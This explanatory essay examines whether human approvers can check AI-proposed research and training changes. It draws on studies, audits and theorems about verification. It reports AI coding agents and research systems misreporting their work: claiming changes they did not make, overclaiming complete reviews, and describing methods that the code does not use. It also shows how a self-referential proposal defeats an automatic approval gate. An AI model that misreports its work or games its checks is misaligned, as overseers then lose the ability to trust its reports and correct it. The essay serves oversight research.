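Experiments with hints test whether a system reports what influenced it. Developers have found that systems also misreport what they did, though an approver can at least check those reports. Much of the evidence of this misreporting comes from coding agents, because they write a description of each change for human reviewers.

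*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests by AI coding agents with the code. About 1.7 per cent matched badly, ranging from 0.4 per cent for Devin to 8.7 per cent for GitHub Copilot. The most common fault among the mismatches people classified by hand, at 45.4 per cent, was claiming a change the agent had not made. Reviewers accepted 115 of the badly described changes, or 28.3 per cent, compared with 80 per cent of the others, which suggests that they noticed many of the problems but not all.

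The true rate is probably higher, because the automatic measure found only 55 per cent of the clear mismatches in a hand-checked sample. It also relied on crude signs, such as a description that mentions tests when no test file changed, so a description could pass and still give a false account of why the change works.

Agents seem less reliable when a task requires thorough reading. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unopened in 67.9 per cent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 per cent of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Runs with false claims were also more likely to miss planted defects than runs that covered every file. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 679 user reports of an agent misrepresenting its own actions, 10.3 per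 cent of the failures in its sample. People seldom post about agents that describe their work accurately, so this figure does not show how often agents misrepresent it.

AI-written research papers are the closest equivalent to a proposal. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, had five automated research systems write 15 papers each across five problems in computer systems, such as sharing work between chips. They checked whether rerunning each paper's code reproduced its reported score, and whether the code used the method the paper described. They left one problem out of the score check because its scores depend on the hardware.

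| System | Reported score reproduced | Described method matched the code |
|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| Sakana AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

DeepScientist's scores were nearly always reproducible, but two thirds of its papers described a different method from the one in the code. For an approver, a reproducible score is therefore little evidence that the accompanying explanation is correct.

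The causes were often mundane. In AutoResearchClaw, the agent that writes the paper never sees how the solution works, so it makes up algorithm names and descriptions from information about the experiments. Sakana's system sometimes reported the best score from any stage of its search. In one paper it reported 25.39, the score of a different version, for a solution that had scored 22.79. Even ScientistOne, which checks each claim against its source, once described a simple routing rule as a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver".

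Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne to meet the same standard that their audit measures, so its lead is unsurprising. The samples are small, and a result of 3 out of 15 is consistent with a true rate from about 7 to 45 per cent. AI judges decided whether methods matched, and people checked a sample. Meng and colleagues warn against comparing Sakana's method score with the others, because the design of Sakana's system was poorly suited to the tasks and its code files contained unrelated material.

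An approver cannot rely on another AI system to find every mismatch. *SciCoQA* (2026), a benchmark of discrepancies between papers and code, reports that the best models are usually right when they flag a discrepancy but miss too many. A reviewer that sees only the paper is even less able to find them. According to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), current AI reviewers could not tell if a system had fabricated every ablation it reported.

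Asking for more written justification does not help much either. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which fabricated justifications could fool an AI assistant that checked authors' answers to a list of questions about their papers.

Work logs are more useful. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports controlled experiments on two automated research systems. Reviewers with the logs and code were far better at detecting faults, such as leaked test data or picking the best result afterwards, than reviewers with only the final paper. Many systems do not make such logs available. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that 83 per cent of 24 research systems had public code, but only 38 per cent came with the random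 seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. A developer can record everything its own system does, so it has no excuse for reviewing that system without logs.

### Claim, artefact and verdict

Every test result in a proposal can be accurate while its main claim remains unsupported. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that combined two versions of a program, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The tests were genuine, but they did not check where the code was uploaded. The agent had uploaded it to the wrong branch, or parallel copy, of the project, so the person who asked for the change did not get it.

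*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, November 2026) offers a useful way to describe such failures. The claim is what the author states. The artefact is what someone runs, such as a script, a simulation or a formal version of a theorem. The verdict is the tool's result for the artefact, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05". If the tool is reliable, its verdict on the artefact can be trusted, but the verdict cannot show that the artefact expresses the claim.

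This gap exists even in mathematics. Lean, a program that checks proofs, confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms. In one published case, the formal version of an estimate used *m* + 5 derivatives where the text had *m* + 4. Lean correctly accepted the proof, but it proved a slightly different statement from the one in the text. Eigner and colleagues report a result by Bastounis and colleagues that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation into formal language preserves the meaning of the original.

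The claim in the labelling proposal is that step labels teach the model to catch its mistakes earlier. The artefact might be a script that trains one model on each kind of label and compares their final answers. A verdict that the new model scores significantly higher would support the claim that the labels raised the score, but it would provide almost no evidence about when the model catches its mistakes. Two AI reviewers could both overlook the difference between these claims, so Eigner and colleagues do not count agreement between AI systems as evidence that a test fits its claim.

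Eigner and colleagues recommend fixing the wording of each claim before any test runs, then having someone translate the test back into an ordinary sentence. Here the sentence might be "the code compares final answers on 500 problems after one training run per method", which makes the gap between the test and the claim obvious. They have demonstrated the mathematical version of their framework on only two claims, so nobody knows how many mismatches it would catch. But writing the sentence takes little effort, and an approver who is not a programmer can compare it with the claim.

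### Testing the reason for the step labels

Experiments on small models can show whether the system's explanation of the step labels is true. The developer needs the work log to find out whether the explanation also gives the system's real reasons.

The developer should begin by deriving a prediction that the explanation makes and its rivals do not. Suppose the model has a chance *e* of making an error at each step and catches a share *d* of its errors. If steps are independent and any uncaught error spoils the answer, it solves an *n*-step problem with probability

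[1 − *e*(1 − *d*)]ⁿ.

If *e* is 5 per cent and the new labels raise *d* from 20 to 40 per cent, the score rises from 92.2 to 94.1 per cent on two-step problems and from 66.5 to 73.7 per cent on ten-step problems. If the labels had only taught the model to use the benchmark's answer format, the gain would be no larger on the longer problems.

A model that made fewer errors would produce the same pattern, so this test alone cannot confirm the explanation. An evaluator could tell the two possibilities apart by planting an error in a half-finished solution and counting how many steps the model takes to correct it. If the explanation is right, the model trained on step labels should correct planted errors sooner.

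Next, the developer should ablate the information about where errors occur, since this is credited with the gain. The run with shuffled step labels can do this if each solution keeps the same number of "unsound" marks and only their positions change. If the gain remains, it did not come from information about where the errors were.

The developer can also place the marks one, three or five steps after the error. The benefit should shrink as the marks get later. In the similar MIT test of batch normalisation, researchers disturbed the condition that was supposed to matter and found that this made little difference.

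All of these experiments could succeed even if the system invented its explanation afterwards. The developer should therefore have its infrastructure automatically log every scheme, score and discarded run, and compare the explanation with that log. If the idea about catching mistakes first appears after the fortieth score, it did not guide the search. An earlier appearance is some evidence that the idea guided the search, but not proof, because a system can write down a reason that has no influence on its choice.

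A variation on the hint experiments would test this more directly. The developer could give a fresh copy of the system the same forty schemes, with the scores rearranged so that a different one ranks first, and ask it to choose one and explain why. Switching to the new top scorer would be reasonable, but if the system does so and credits some other advantage without mentioning the score, its explanations are not faithful. The test needs no training runs, though a system that recognised the test might answer more candidly than usual.

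If the explanation is true but the system wrote it afterwards, the approver can use it to predict where the labels will help, but should discount the reported gain to account for the forty attempts. If the explanation guided the search but turns out to be false, there is no sign of a hidden aim, but the approver has little reason to expect the gain to carry over to the flagship. The approver might also find in the log a consideration that the justification left out, for example that the system preferred a labelling model because the two shared a base. In that case the approver should refuse the proposal until someone has investigated, however high the score.

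## Whether checking AI research is easier than producing it

People who approve an AI system's research may have to judge work they could not have done themselves. For example, an approver who would never have thought of labelling each step of a solution might still be able to tell whether the labels work. Human approval is useful only if approvers can judge most of the research that AI systems propose, which depends on whether checking research is easier than inventing it.

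### The case that checking is easier

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a Sudoku. Solving one takes a long time because there are many possibilities to try, but checking a finished grid is trivial.

Computer scientists study the same difference. NP is, roughly, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and P is the class of problems that a computer can quickly solve. Most computer scientists believe P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, some problems are much harder to solve than to check.

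In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike applies this idea to a hypothetical language model that writes an entire code base. People would struggle to find all the subtle bugs in it, but if a second model pointed out a possible bug, a person could tell much more easily whether it was real. Similarly, reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and auditors often catch a fraud with far less effort than it took to commit.

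Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has sometimes summarised his view as "verification is easier than generation". John Wentworth, who disagrees with him, writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that he suspects Christiano holds a stronger belief, that checking is generally easy. The difference matters to an approver because checking a new training method could take a tenth of the skill needed to invent it and still be beyond anyone at the company.

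### Flaws that nobody looks for

The comparison between research and NP problems is weaker than it seems, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. For other problems, checking can be harder than producing. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

A defender of the argument can reply that an approver doesn't have to judge every possible proposal. If someone multiplies two large primes and shows you only the result, you might be unable to confirm that it is the product of two primes, but you can ask for the primes and check them quickly. An approver could likewise require each proposal to come with evidence that makes it easy to check, and send back any that lack it.

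This works well when the approver knows what evidence to ask for. Wentworth's objection concerns flaws that the approver would never think of. For example, he thinks many of the ordinary things in his house, such as his keyboard, refrigerator and water bottle, have avoidable flaws that buyers don't notice, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

Checking a refrigerator is still easier than producing one, since most buyers would make a far worse refrigerator themselves, but this does not help a buyer whose refrigerator has a dangerous fault. Confirming that there are no faults is harder than confirming a suspected fault, because a person has to look everywhere, including places that have not occurred to them, instead of in one place. It is harder still if the producer is trying to hide something.

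### Three kinds of research

How hard research is to check depends on what feedback people can get. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work. In "number go up" work, researchers try to improve a clear score, such as how well a model predicts text. In ordinary empirical science, they must also judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging such work, because they can test an interpretation with further experiments and check the mathematics. In conceptual work, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue. Carlsmith has much less confidence in human judgment here, because experts in these fields often disagree for decades.

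Carlsmith's categories apply better to the separate claims in a proposal than to the proposal as a whole. The table shows one way to sort some typical claims about training changes.

| Claim | Main way to check it | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| The new training code is faster and gives the same output | Time it and compare outputs | Score |
| Step labels raise the mathematics score | Repeated runs on fresh questions | Score |
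| Step labels help because they show where errors occur | Experiments that could prove the explanation wrong | Empirical science |
| The gain will carry over to the flagship model | Trials at several sizes | Empirical science |
| The tests cover every serious way the new model could fail | Argument, with some help from experiments | Mostly conceptual |
| The new model is safe enough to help design its successor | Argument that combines many kinds of evidence | Mostly conceptual |

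The labelling proposal depends on nearly all of these claims. An approver could settle the question about the score in a week and still have no reliable way to judge whether the flagship model would be safe.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that empirical work will be enough to build AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Those systems could then help people find better ways to judge conceptual work. But he first makes this argument for AI systems that are not scheming against people. He points out that researchers usually have good reason to think that a human colleague is trying to do honest work. An approver who has less evidence that an AI system is trying to do honest work has to rely more on the research itself.

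### How well people judge machine-learning research

Machine learning is mostly an empirical science, and its conferences provide some evidence of how consistently experts judge its papers. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees' average scores correlated at about 0.58 and that they disagreed on whether to accept 23 per cent of the papers.

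The two NeurIPS committees disagreed on 23 per cent of the papers they both reviewed. NeurIPS rejects most papers, so the committees would often have agreed by chance. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5 per cent. At the same acceptance rate, 23 per cent disagreement would mean that each committee rejected about 46 per cent of the papers that the other accepted. Some of this disagreement was probably about which papers were interesting, which matters less to an approver than whether the results are correct.

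Research plans seem even harder to judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, and chance would give 50. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Among judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about, agreement with the researchers in a different pair rose to 68 per cent. It reached 77 per cent on a final set of 92 comparisons, limited to proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

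Discussion therefore seems worth the time. Because the pairs talked separately, the higher agreement did not come only from people persuading each other. But nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers could have agreed and still been wrong.

Si and colleagues (2025) tested how research ideas from a language model fare when people carry them out. Reviewers had earlier rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. The study recruited 43 researchers, who were each randomly assigned an idea from either the model or the human experts, spent more than 100 hours on it, and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas, which eliminated the AI's lead. This result is a good reason for an approver to insist on a small trial before judging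 an idea. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *AI for Auto-Research*, that AI systems can produce plausible research faster than they can show it to be correct.

FARS, an AI system built by Tang and colleagues, chose its own topics within machine learning, ran the experiments and wrote 166 papers in 417 hours, at a cost of about $1,120 each. Tang and colleagues selected 88 volunteers with reviewing experience, most of them doctoral students, and gave them access to the code, logs and raw results. Over about three weeks, 55 of the volunteers wrote 282 usable reviews of 140 papers. Nobody reviewed the other 26, and 45 papers had only one review.

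The reviewers used a scale from 0 to 10 in steps of two, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. The average rating was 3.17, and no reviewer gave more than a 6. In 39 of the 140 papers, at least one reviewer reported an integrity problem, such as an invented citation or a result that could not be verified.

All reviewers gave the same rating for 28.4 per cent of the 95 papers with two or more reviews. Ratings drawn at random from all 282 reviews would have matched about 22 per cent of the time, so exact agreement was only slightly better than chance. But most disagreements were small. The ratings differed by more than one step for about a quarter of the papers.

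Reviewers were also more confident when they rejected a paper. On a five-point scale, their average confidence was 4.30 for papers they rated 0 and 3.46 for papers they rated 6. This fits Wentworth's objection, since a single serious fault is enough to reject a paper, while accepting it means trusting that there are none. Tang and colleagues had no independent record of which papers were sound, so they could not measure how many faults the reviewers missed.

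### Confirming one error at a time

If confirming an error is easier than finding one, separating the two tasks might help. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematical proofs in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They used AI models for both tasks and aimed to reduce the number of wrong proofs that human experts would have to read.

The OSVerify method divides a proof into smaller and smaller parts. A model looks at the whole proof and at each part, and lists anything that might be wrong. A second model, the validator, then checks each suspected error 16 times, deciding each time whether the error is real and, if so, whether it ruins the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if the validator decides often enough that the same error is real and ruins the proof.

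Nie and colleagues set the threshold so that OSVerify would reject no more than 5 per cent of correct proofs. They compared it with asking the same model 16 times whether the whole proof was valid. On research-level problems, an open OpenAI model rejected 35.9 per cent of the wrong proofs when it judged them whole and 58.0 per cent when it used OSVerify. Training the validator further raised the OSVerify figure to 62.3 per cent. These figures may be slightly too high, because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same proofs they tested.

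If only 5 per cent of proofs were correct, experts would have to read about 13.8 proofs for each correct one they found with whole-proof judgments, and about 9.4 with OSVerify. This is a useful reduction, and it supports Leike's claim that a specific criticism is easier to judge than a whole piece of work.

The results also support Wentworth. On a set of competition problems, the method rejected about 85 per cent of the wrong proofs. The validator could do little to raise that rate because it was limited by the errors the first model found. Most of the remaining 15 per cent seem to have got through because the first model had missed the fatal error. Even experts can overlook errors in finished work. When Nie and colleagues used stronger models to review 11 OpenAI preprints, they found real mistakes in every one, although the main conclusions survived correction.

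An approver of training changes would need to set the threshold differently. Nie and colleagues wanted to avoid losing rare correct proofs, and they could let many wrong ones through because experts would read them afterwards. The approver may be the last person to check a dangerous change, so it would be more sensible to limit the share of bad proposals that get through, even if that means rejecting more good ones. Unlike a proof, a training change can also be dangerous without containing an error, since a method could work exactly as described and still make a model deceptive.

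### AI's growing research judgment

While people struggle to judge AI research consistently, AI systems are getting better at deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight machine-learning tasks. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt could use 40 hours on a single AI chip. The baseline for each task was the best attempt by any of 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions but without AI help in designing experiments.

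Efficiency was measured by the computing time needed to reach the same result. If the expert used 40 hours of computing time and the model used 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, compared with the experts', had doubled only about every 15 months.

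Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that were easy to score, and a clear score seems to help the models. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The models also relied on known techniques. None of the 540 official submissions that an AI reviewer classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the human ones.

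The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the people who made the strongest attempts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An approver who could not have designed the experiments can still ask how often the system repeated them.

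Anthropic's comparison of next steps in research sessions measures judgment more directly, but its results are harder to interpret. Where researchers had taken an unproductive turn, the models' win rate rose from 51 per cent for Anthropic's best model in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. The win rate was 20 per cent at moments when researchers had chosen well. If the 64 and 20 per cent rates held in general, researchers would have to go wrong more than about two thirds of the time for the models to make the better choice overall. That seems unlikely, so the figures suggest that the models were improving quickly but had not overtaken Anthropic's researchers.

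So far, AI systems most clearly outperform people on tasks with a score, such as TasteVal and Anthropic's experiment on weak supervision. The results of these tasks are also the easiest for people to check. Approvers will have a harder job if AI systems become equally good at research without a clear score, because they will then be judging work that is both beyond their own ability and hard to test.

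### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

A developer with too few reviewers might want a program to approve changes instead. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls such a program a gate. It receives the current system and a proposed replacement, and it must always stop and answer yes or no. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can approve every real improvement and nothing else across all possible proposals.

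The proof uses a very simple measure of quality. A system scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a fixed task, and 0 if it does anything else. The current system scores 0. The proposed replacement contains a copy of the gate and follows three steps:

1. Run the gate on the current system and this replacement.
2. If the gate approves the replacement, output 0.
3. If the gate refuses it, output 1.

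If the gate approves the replacement, the replacement scores 0 and is not an improvement. If the gate refuses it, the replacement scores 1 and is a real improvement, so the gate is wrong either way. The replacement can refer to itself because Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in logic, guarantees that a program can use its own code.

Letting the gate make random choices does not solve the problem, because its chance of error will still be at least a third on some proposal. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome replacement harder to build, but the replacement still exists. Asking the gate only to pick one improvement from a list of proposals, instead of judging each one, does not help either.

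The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often a real gate would fail. It also rules out only having both guarantees at once. For example, a gate that rejects every change never approves a bad one. A gate that requires a mathematical proof of improvement, like the original Gödel machine, can also avoid bad approvals, but Moser and colleagues show that it will miss infinitely many real improvements.

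### What bounded testing restores

Developers test systems for a limited time. If a gate takes a fixed number of proposals and gives each one a time limit, it can run them all and select one with a better score, if there is one. The trick in the proof no longer works, because a replacement that runs the whole gate inside itself exceeds the time limit and scores 0.

This guarantee covers only the measured score. Moser and colleagues give an example in which the measured score rises with every update while the system gets worse. In their example, the original system can solve all six tasks but takes slightly too long on each. Each update makes the system fast enough at one more task but unable to do another.

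| Updates approved | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate judges the measured score correctly every time, and no one is attempting deception. Comparing the latest version with a much older one would not reveal the loss either if both had the same time limit. A longer limit would reveal it, so Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with more time. They do not know how quickly such losses could build up if the proposing system adapted to the schedule.

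Feedback from a gate can also make the search for an acceptable proposal much faster. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) compared two searches in a program-repair experiment. The first tried programs in order. The second received, after each failure, an input on which the program had gone wrong, and it skipped any later program that would fail on the same input. The second search needed about 10 attempts on average, compared with 1,094 for the first.

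Lu's checker tested every possible input, so the faster search never led it to accept a wrong program. If a checker misses some faults, the same feedback could lead a proposing system to those faults sooner. Asking an AI judge the same question many times would not necessarily help because, as Lu points out, repeated agreement does not establish that the judge is correct.

### What the theorems mean for human approvers

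Moser and colleagues' theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because the person's judgment is not part of a program. Moser and colleagues see this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated process. But the theorems do not show that people would decide better. If an approver signs whatever passes the automatic tests, the gate gives the same answers as the tests alone and has the same limits.

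Approvers have an advantage if they can refuse whatever they cannot check, because they then don't need to recognise every improvement. They can ask for a simpler version, a smaller trial or a clearer explanation, and refuse if none arrives. If a replacement contained a copy of the procedure used to approve it and behaved differently depending on that procedure's result, a sensible approver would reject it at once, even if that meant losing a real improvement.

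The drawbacks of this caution depend on the kind of claim. It would block few good proposals for faster training code, because people can check most of them. But a strict approver might have to refuse almost every claim that a flagship model is safe enough to help design its successor, and the developer would then have a strong incentive to look for a less strict approver.

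## How much the approver must understand

An approver who refuses whatever they cannot check must still decide what counts as checking. For the labelling proposal, they could ask only for evidence that the new labels raise the score, or they could require a full account of what the labels teach the model. No developer could give such an account for any large model today.

### That it works, how it came about and why it works

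An approver needs repeated runs on fresh questions to know that the step labels work. Understanding how the change came about means knowing which model wrote the labels, how many schemes the system tried and what the new training code does. Understanding why the labels work means knowing what a model learns from them that it would not learn from labels on whole answers.

People can have some of this knowledge without the rest. Engineers who used batch normalisation knew each step and had good evidence that it worked, but the usual explanation of why it worked was wrong. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues that whether understanding is adequate depends on who needs it, what they need to understand and for what purpose. An approver's purpose is to refuse bad proposals and accept good ones, so each kind of knowledge is worth requiring only as far as it helps them do that.

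An approver needs at least evidence that the change works. This evidence rules out proposals whose gains come from luck or cheating, but it covers only the conditions and properties that somebody tested. Knowing how the change was developed can expose problems that no score would show, such as a labelling model that shares a base model with the successor. A developer can always supply this knowledge if it keeps good records.

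Knowing why the change works would help most in untested conditions, but people rarely know this, even when they did all the design work themselves. Bodkin and colleagues quote Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, who observe that an AI system's behaviour is emergent and that nobody can yet determine it from the system's code and parameters. An approver who insisted on a full explanation would have had to refuse every frontier model so far.

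### Drugs with unknown mechanisms

Medicine's demanding approval process does not require anyone to know why a treatment works. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970 based on how patients responded, and researchers still disagree about its mechanism. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a settled explanation of how they cause unconsciousness.

Drug regulators are much stricter about how a manufacturer makes a drug, and the heparin scandal of 2008 shows why. The FDA received reports of dozens of deaths among patients who had taken contaminated heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines. Someone in the Chinese supply chain had apparently added a cheaper substance that resembled heparin closely enough to pass the standard tests. The FDA had never inspected the plant that supplied the ingredient, because it had confused that plant with another. The laboratories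 understood their tests but had designed them to find other impurities.

Medicine is a less reassuring precedent for how much an approver needs explained. Drug companies test a medicine on the kind of patient who will take it, but the trials of the step labels use small models instead of the flagship model. A model might also recognise a test and behave better during it, which a drug cannot do. The further an approver has to extrapolate from the tests, the more they need to know why a change works.

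### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues demand more understanding than the FDA does. Their claim that approval without comprehension is meaningless seems too strong, because someone who knew nothing about step labels but ran good tests would still refuse many bad proposals. But that person would have no protection against faults the tests missed, and might not notice an unsuitable test.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, similar to a doctoral oral exam, to find out whether people understand the work they accept. The auditors would ideally be outside experts who spend months inside the company. They would choose a contribution, such as a new dataset or a change to the training method, and study its code, records and results without telling the team. They would then call a meeting at short notice so that the team has no time to cram.

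In the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, the team explains what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must disclose anything they learned after finishing the work, because the audit tests what they understood at the time.

The required depth varies with the subject:

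- **Deep understanding** of the architecture and design, the behaviour of the software, and the process that led to the result.
- **Familiarity** with the key findings and the analysis of results, including signs of appropriate diligence.
- **Limited understanding** of the model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour. Nobody has to explain more than the industry as a whole can.

The audits are therefore strictest about how a change came about and most lenient about why it works. This makes them feasible, because they don't require explanations that nobody has. One weakness is that the standard of "what the industry understands" could fall without any developer failing an audit, if people everywhere leave the study of model behaviour to AI systems.

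A contribution passes if at least one person can answer adequately on every important aspect. A gap in a less important area can lead to a conditional pass, with a deadline for fixing it. A single critical gap fails the contribution, and the developer must then pause the release of every system that depends on it, including for internal use, until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the unit responsible would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, and managers may not punish individuals for a bad result.

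With Claude's help, Bodkin and colleagues wrote two fictional examples that show what an audit would and would not catch. In one, a team has built a tool that tries many training settings and automatically passes the best checkpoint to other teams. The team leader tells the auditors that the tool ignores runs that stop early. When the auditors ask to see the code, they find that the tool fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Colleagues had reviewed every change to the tool, but no one in the room knew about this, and the team fails the audit.

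In the other example, an engineer notices a six-point swing on a reasoning benchmark, runs the test again and reports only the second result. The engineer cannot justify excluding the first run. The team still passes, because the engineer knows what happened and can discuss the mistake, and the auditors only recommend more rigour. Bodkin and colleagues want to keep failures of understanding separate from errors of scientific judgment, partly so that people have less reason to hide their errors. That is sensible for an audit, but an approver would be wrong to take a pass to mean that the result is sound. Familiarity with the findings also seems too low a standard for the approver, whose decision rests on those findings.

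The audits also might not cover the approver, since auditors question the people who directed the work and accepted its results. A manager who approves a training run on the advice of a team that passed its audit is relying on the team's understanding. That may be reasonable if the team can refuse the run, but it is much less so if its members only answer the manager's questions.

### What a sample of audits can detect

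Auditing everything would be expensive, so Bodkin and colleagues would audit a sample. If the team would fail on a share *f* of contributions, and the auditors choose *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With a failure rate of 25 per cent, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance. A lower failure rate requires many more audits.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
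|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These figures assume that failures are independent and that auditors recognise each one. If auditors noticed only half of the failures, they would need 35 audits instead of 17 for the same 99 per cent chance of detecting at least one failure from a developer with a true failure rate of 25 per cent.

The sample measures a developer's habits but provides little protection against any particular dangerous change. Suppose a developer completes 1,000 contributions in a quarter and auditors examine 17 at random. A dangerous change that nobody understands has a 98.3 per cent chance of escaping the audit. Bodkin and colleagues would also let auditors choose contributions that are important or look risky, which would make them more likely to examine such a change. For a training change to a flagship model, the developer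 should not leave the audit to chance and could make it a condition of approval.

The approver could not examine every contribution this closely. In the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues suggest, two full-time auditors would spend about 1,000 hours on 22 audits over three months. At that rate, examining all 1,000 contributions in a quarter would take about 90 auditors with expert knowledge of frontier AI.

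Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a frontier developer. The grading rules are untested, and it is unclear how often two auditors would agree. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a pilot finding no gaps could not show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were bad at detecting ignorance.

### Signs that people are reading less

Bodkin and colleagues examined code review in 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI, to see whether human attention is already declining. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end of that period, at least 17 per cent of proposed changes showed traces of AI authorship, and the median regular contributor was submitting 2.83 times as much code as in early 2024.

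People reviewed about 80 per cent of the merged changes that had no detectable AI involvement, roughly the same share as before. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight points lower, but this gap disappeared when projects with more active contributors were given more weight. Among 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, the share of changes reviewed by another person fell from about half to less than 30 per cent, though the drop was smaller among projects that were active throughout.

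Human reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines of the code they did review. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36 per cent of its early 2024 level for AI-written changes and to 46 per cent for other changes. The amount of code had almost tripled, which suggests that reviewers were writing about as many comments in total as before, or slightly more (2.83 × 0.36 ≈ 1.0 and 2.83 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3). This estimate is rough because the figures come from different groups of contributors.

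Reviewers may leave fewer comments per line without understanding the code any less. The code may have improved, automatic reviewers may have caught minor problems first, and the line counts include generated files that nobody would read closely. Open-source projects may also differ from the private work of frontier developers. The data is consistent with the claim that the volume of code is overwhelming reviewers, but does not establish it.

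Researchers at those developers describe the same trend in their own work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research driven by models, and that he barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, wrote that staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first produced, although people still read the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

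These remarks come from only a few people, and others at the same companies may read more carefully, but a change in working methods suggests the same thing. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said the company was at step 3 of his scale of AI adoption and moving towards step 4. At step 3 people intervene only in exceptional cases, and at step 4 Claude starts most of the agents. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither step includes any check on whether people understand the work.

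### A minimum level of understanding

Bodkin and colleagues built their audits on an idea from *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which argues that oversight needs a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold". This threshold is the minimum a person in a given role must understand for their oversight of an AI system to be more than nominal. Someone who understands less can still click "approve" but cannot govern what they approve.

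The threshold involves three abilities, and Lin and colleagues think strength in one cannot make up for lacking another. Verification is finding unsupported steps and contradictions in fluent output. Reconstruction is rebuilding the reasoning behind a result, including its assumptions and trade-offs, when the system fails or misleads. Boundary awareness is recognising when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and then stopping.

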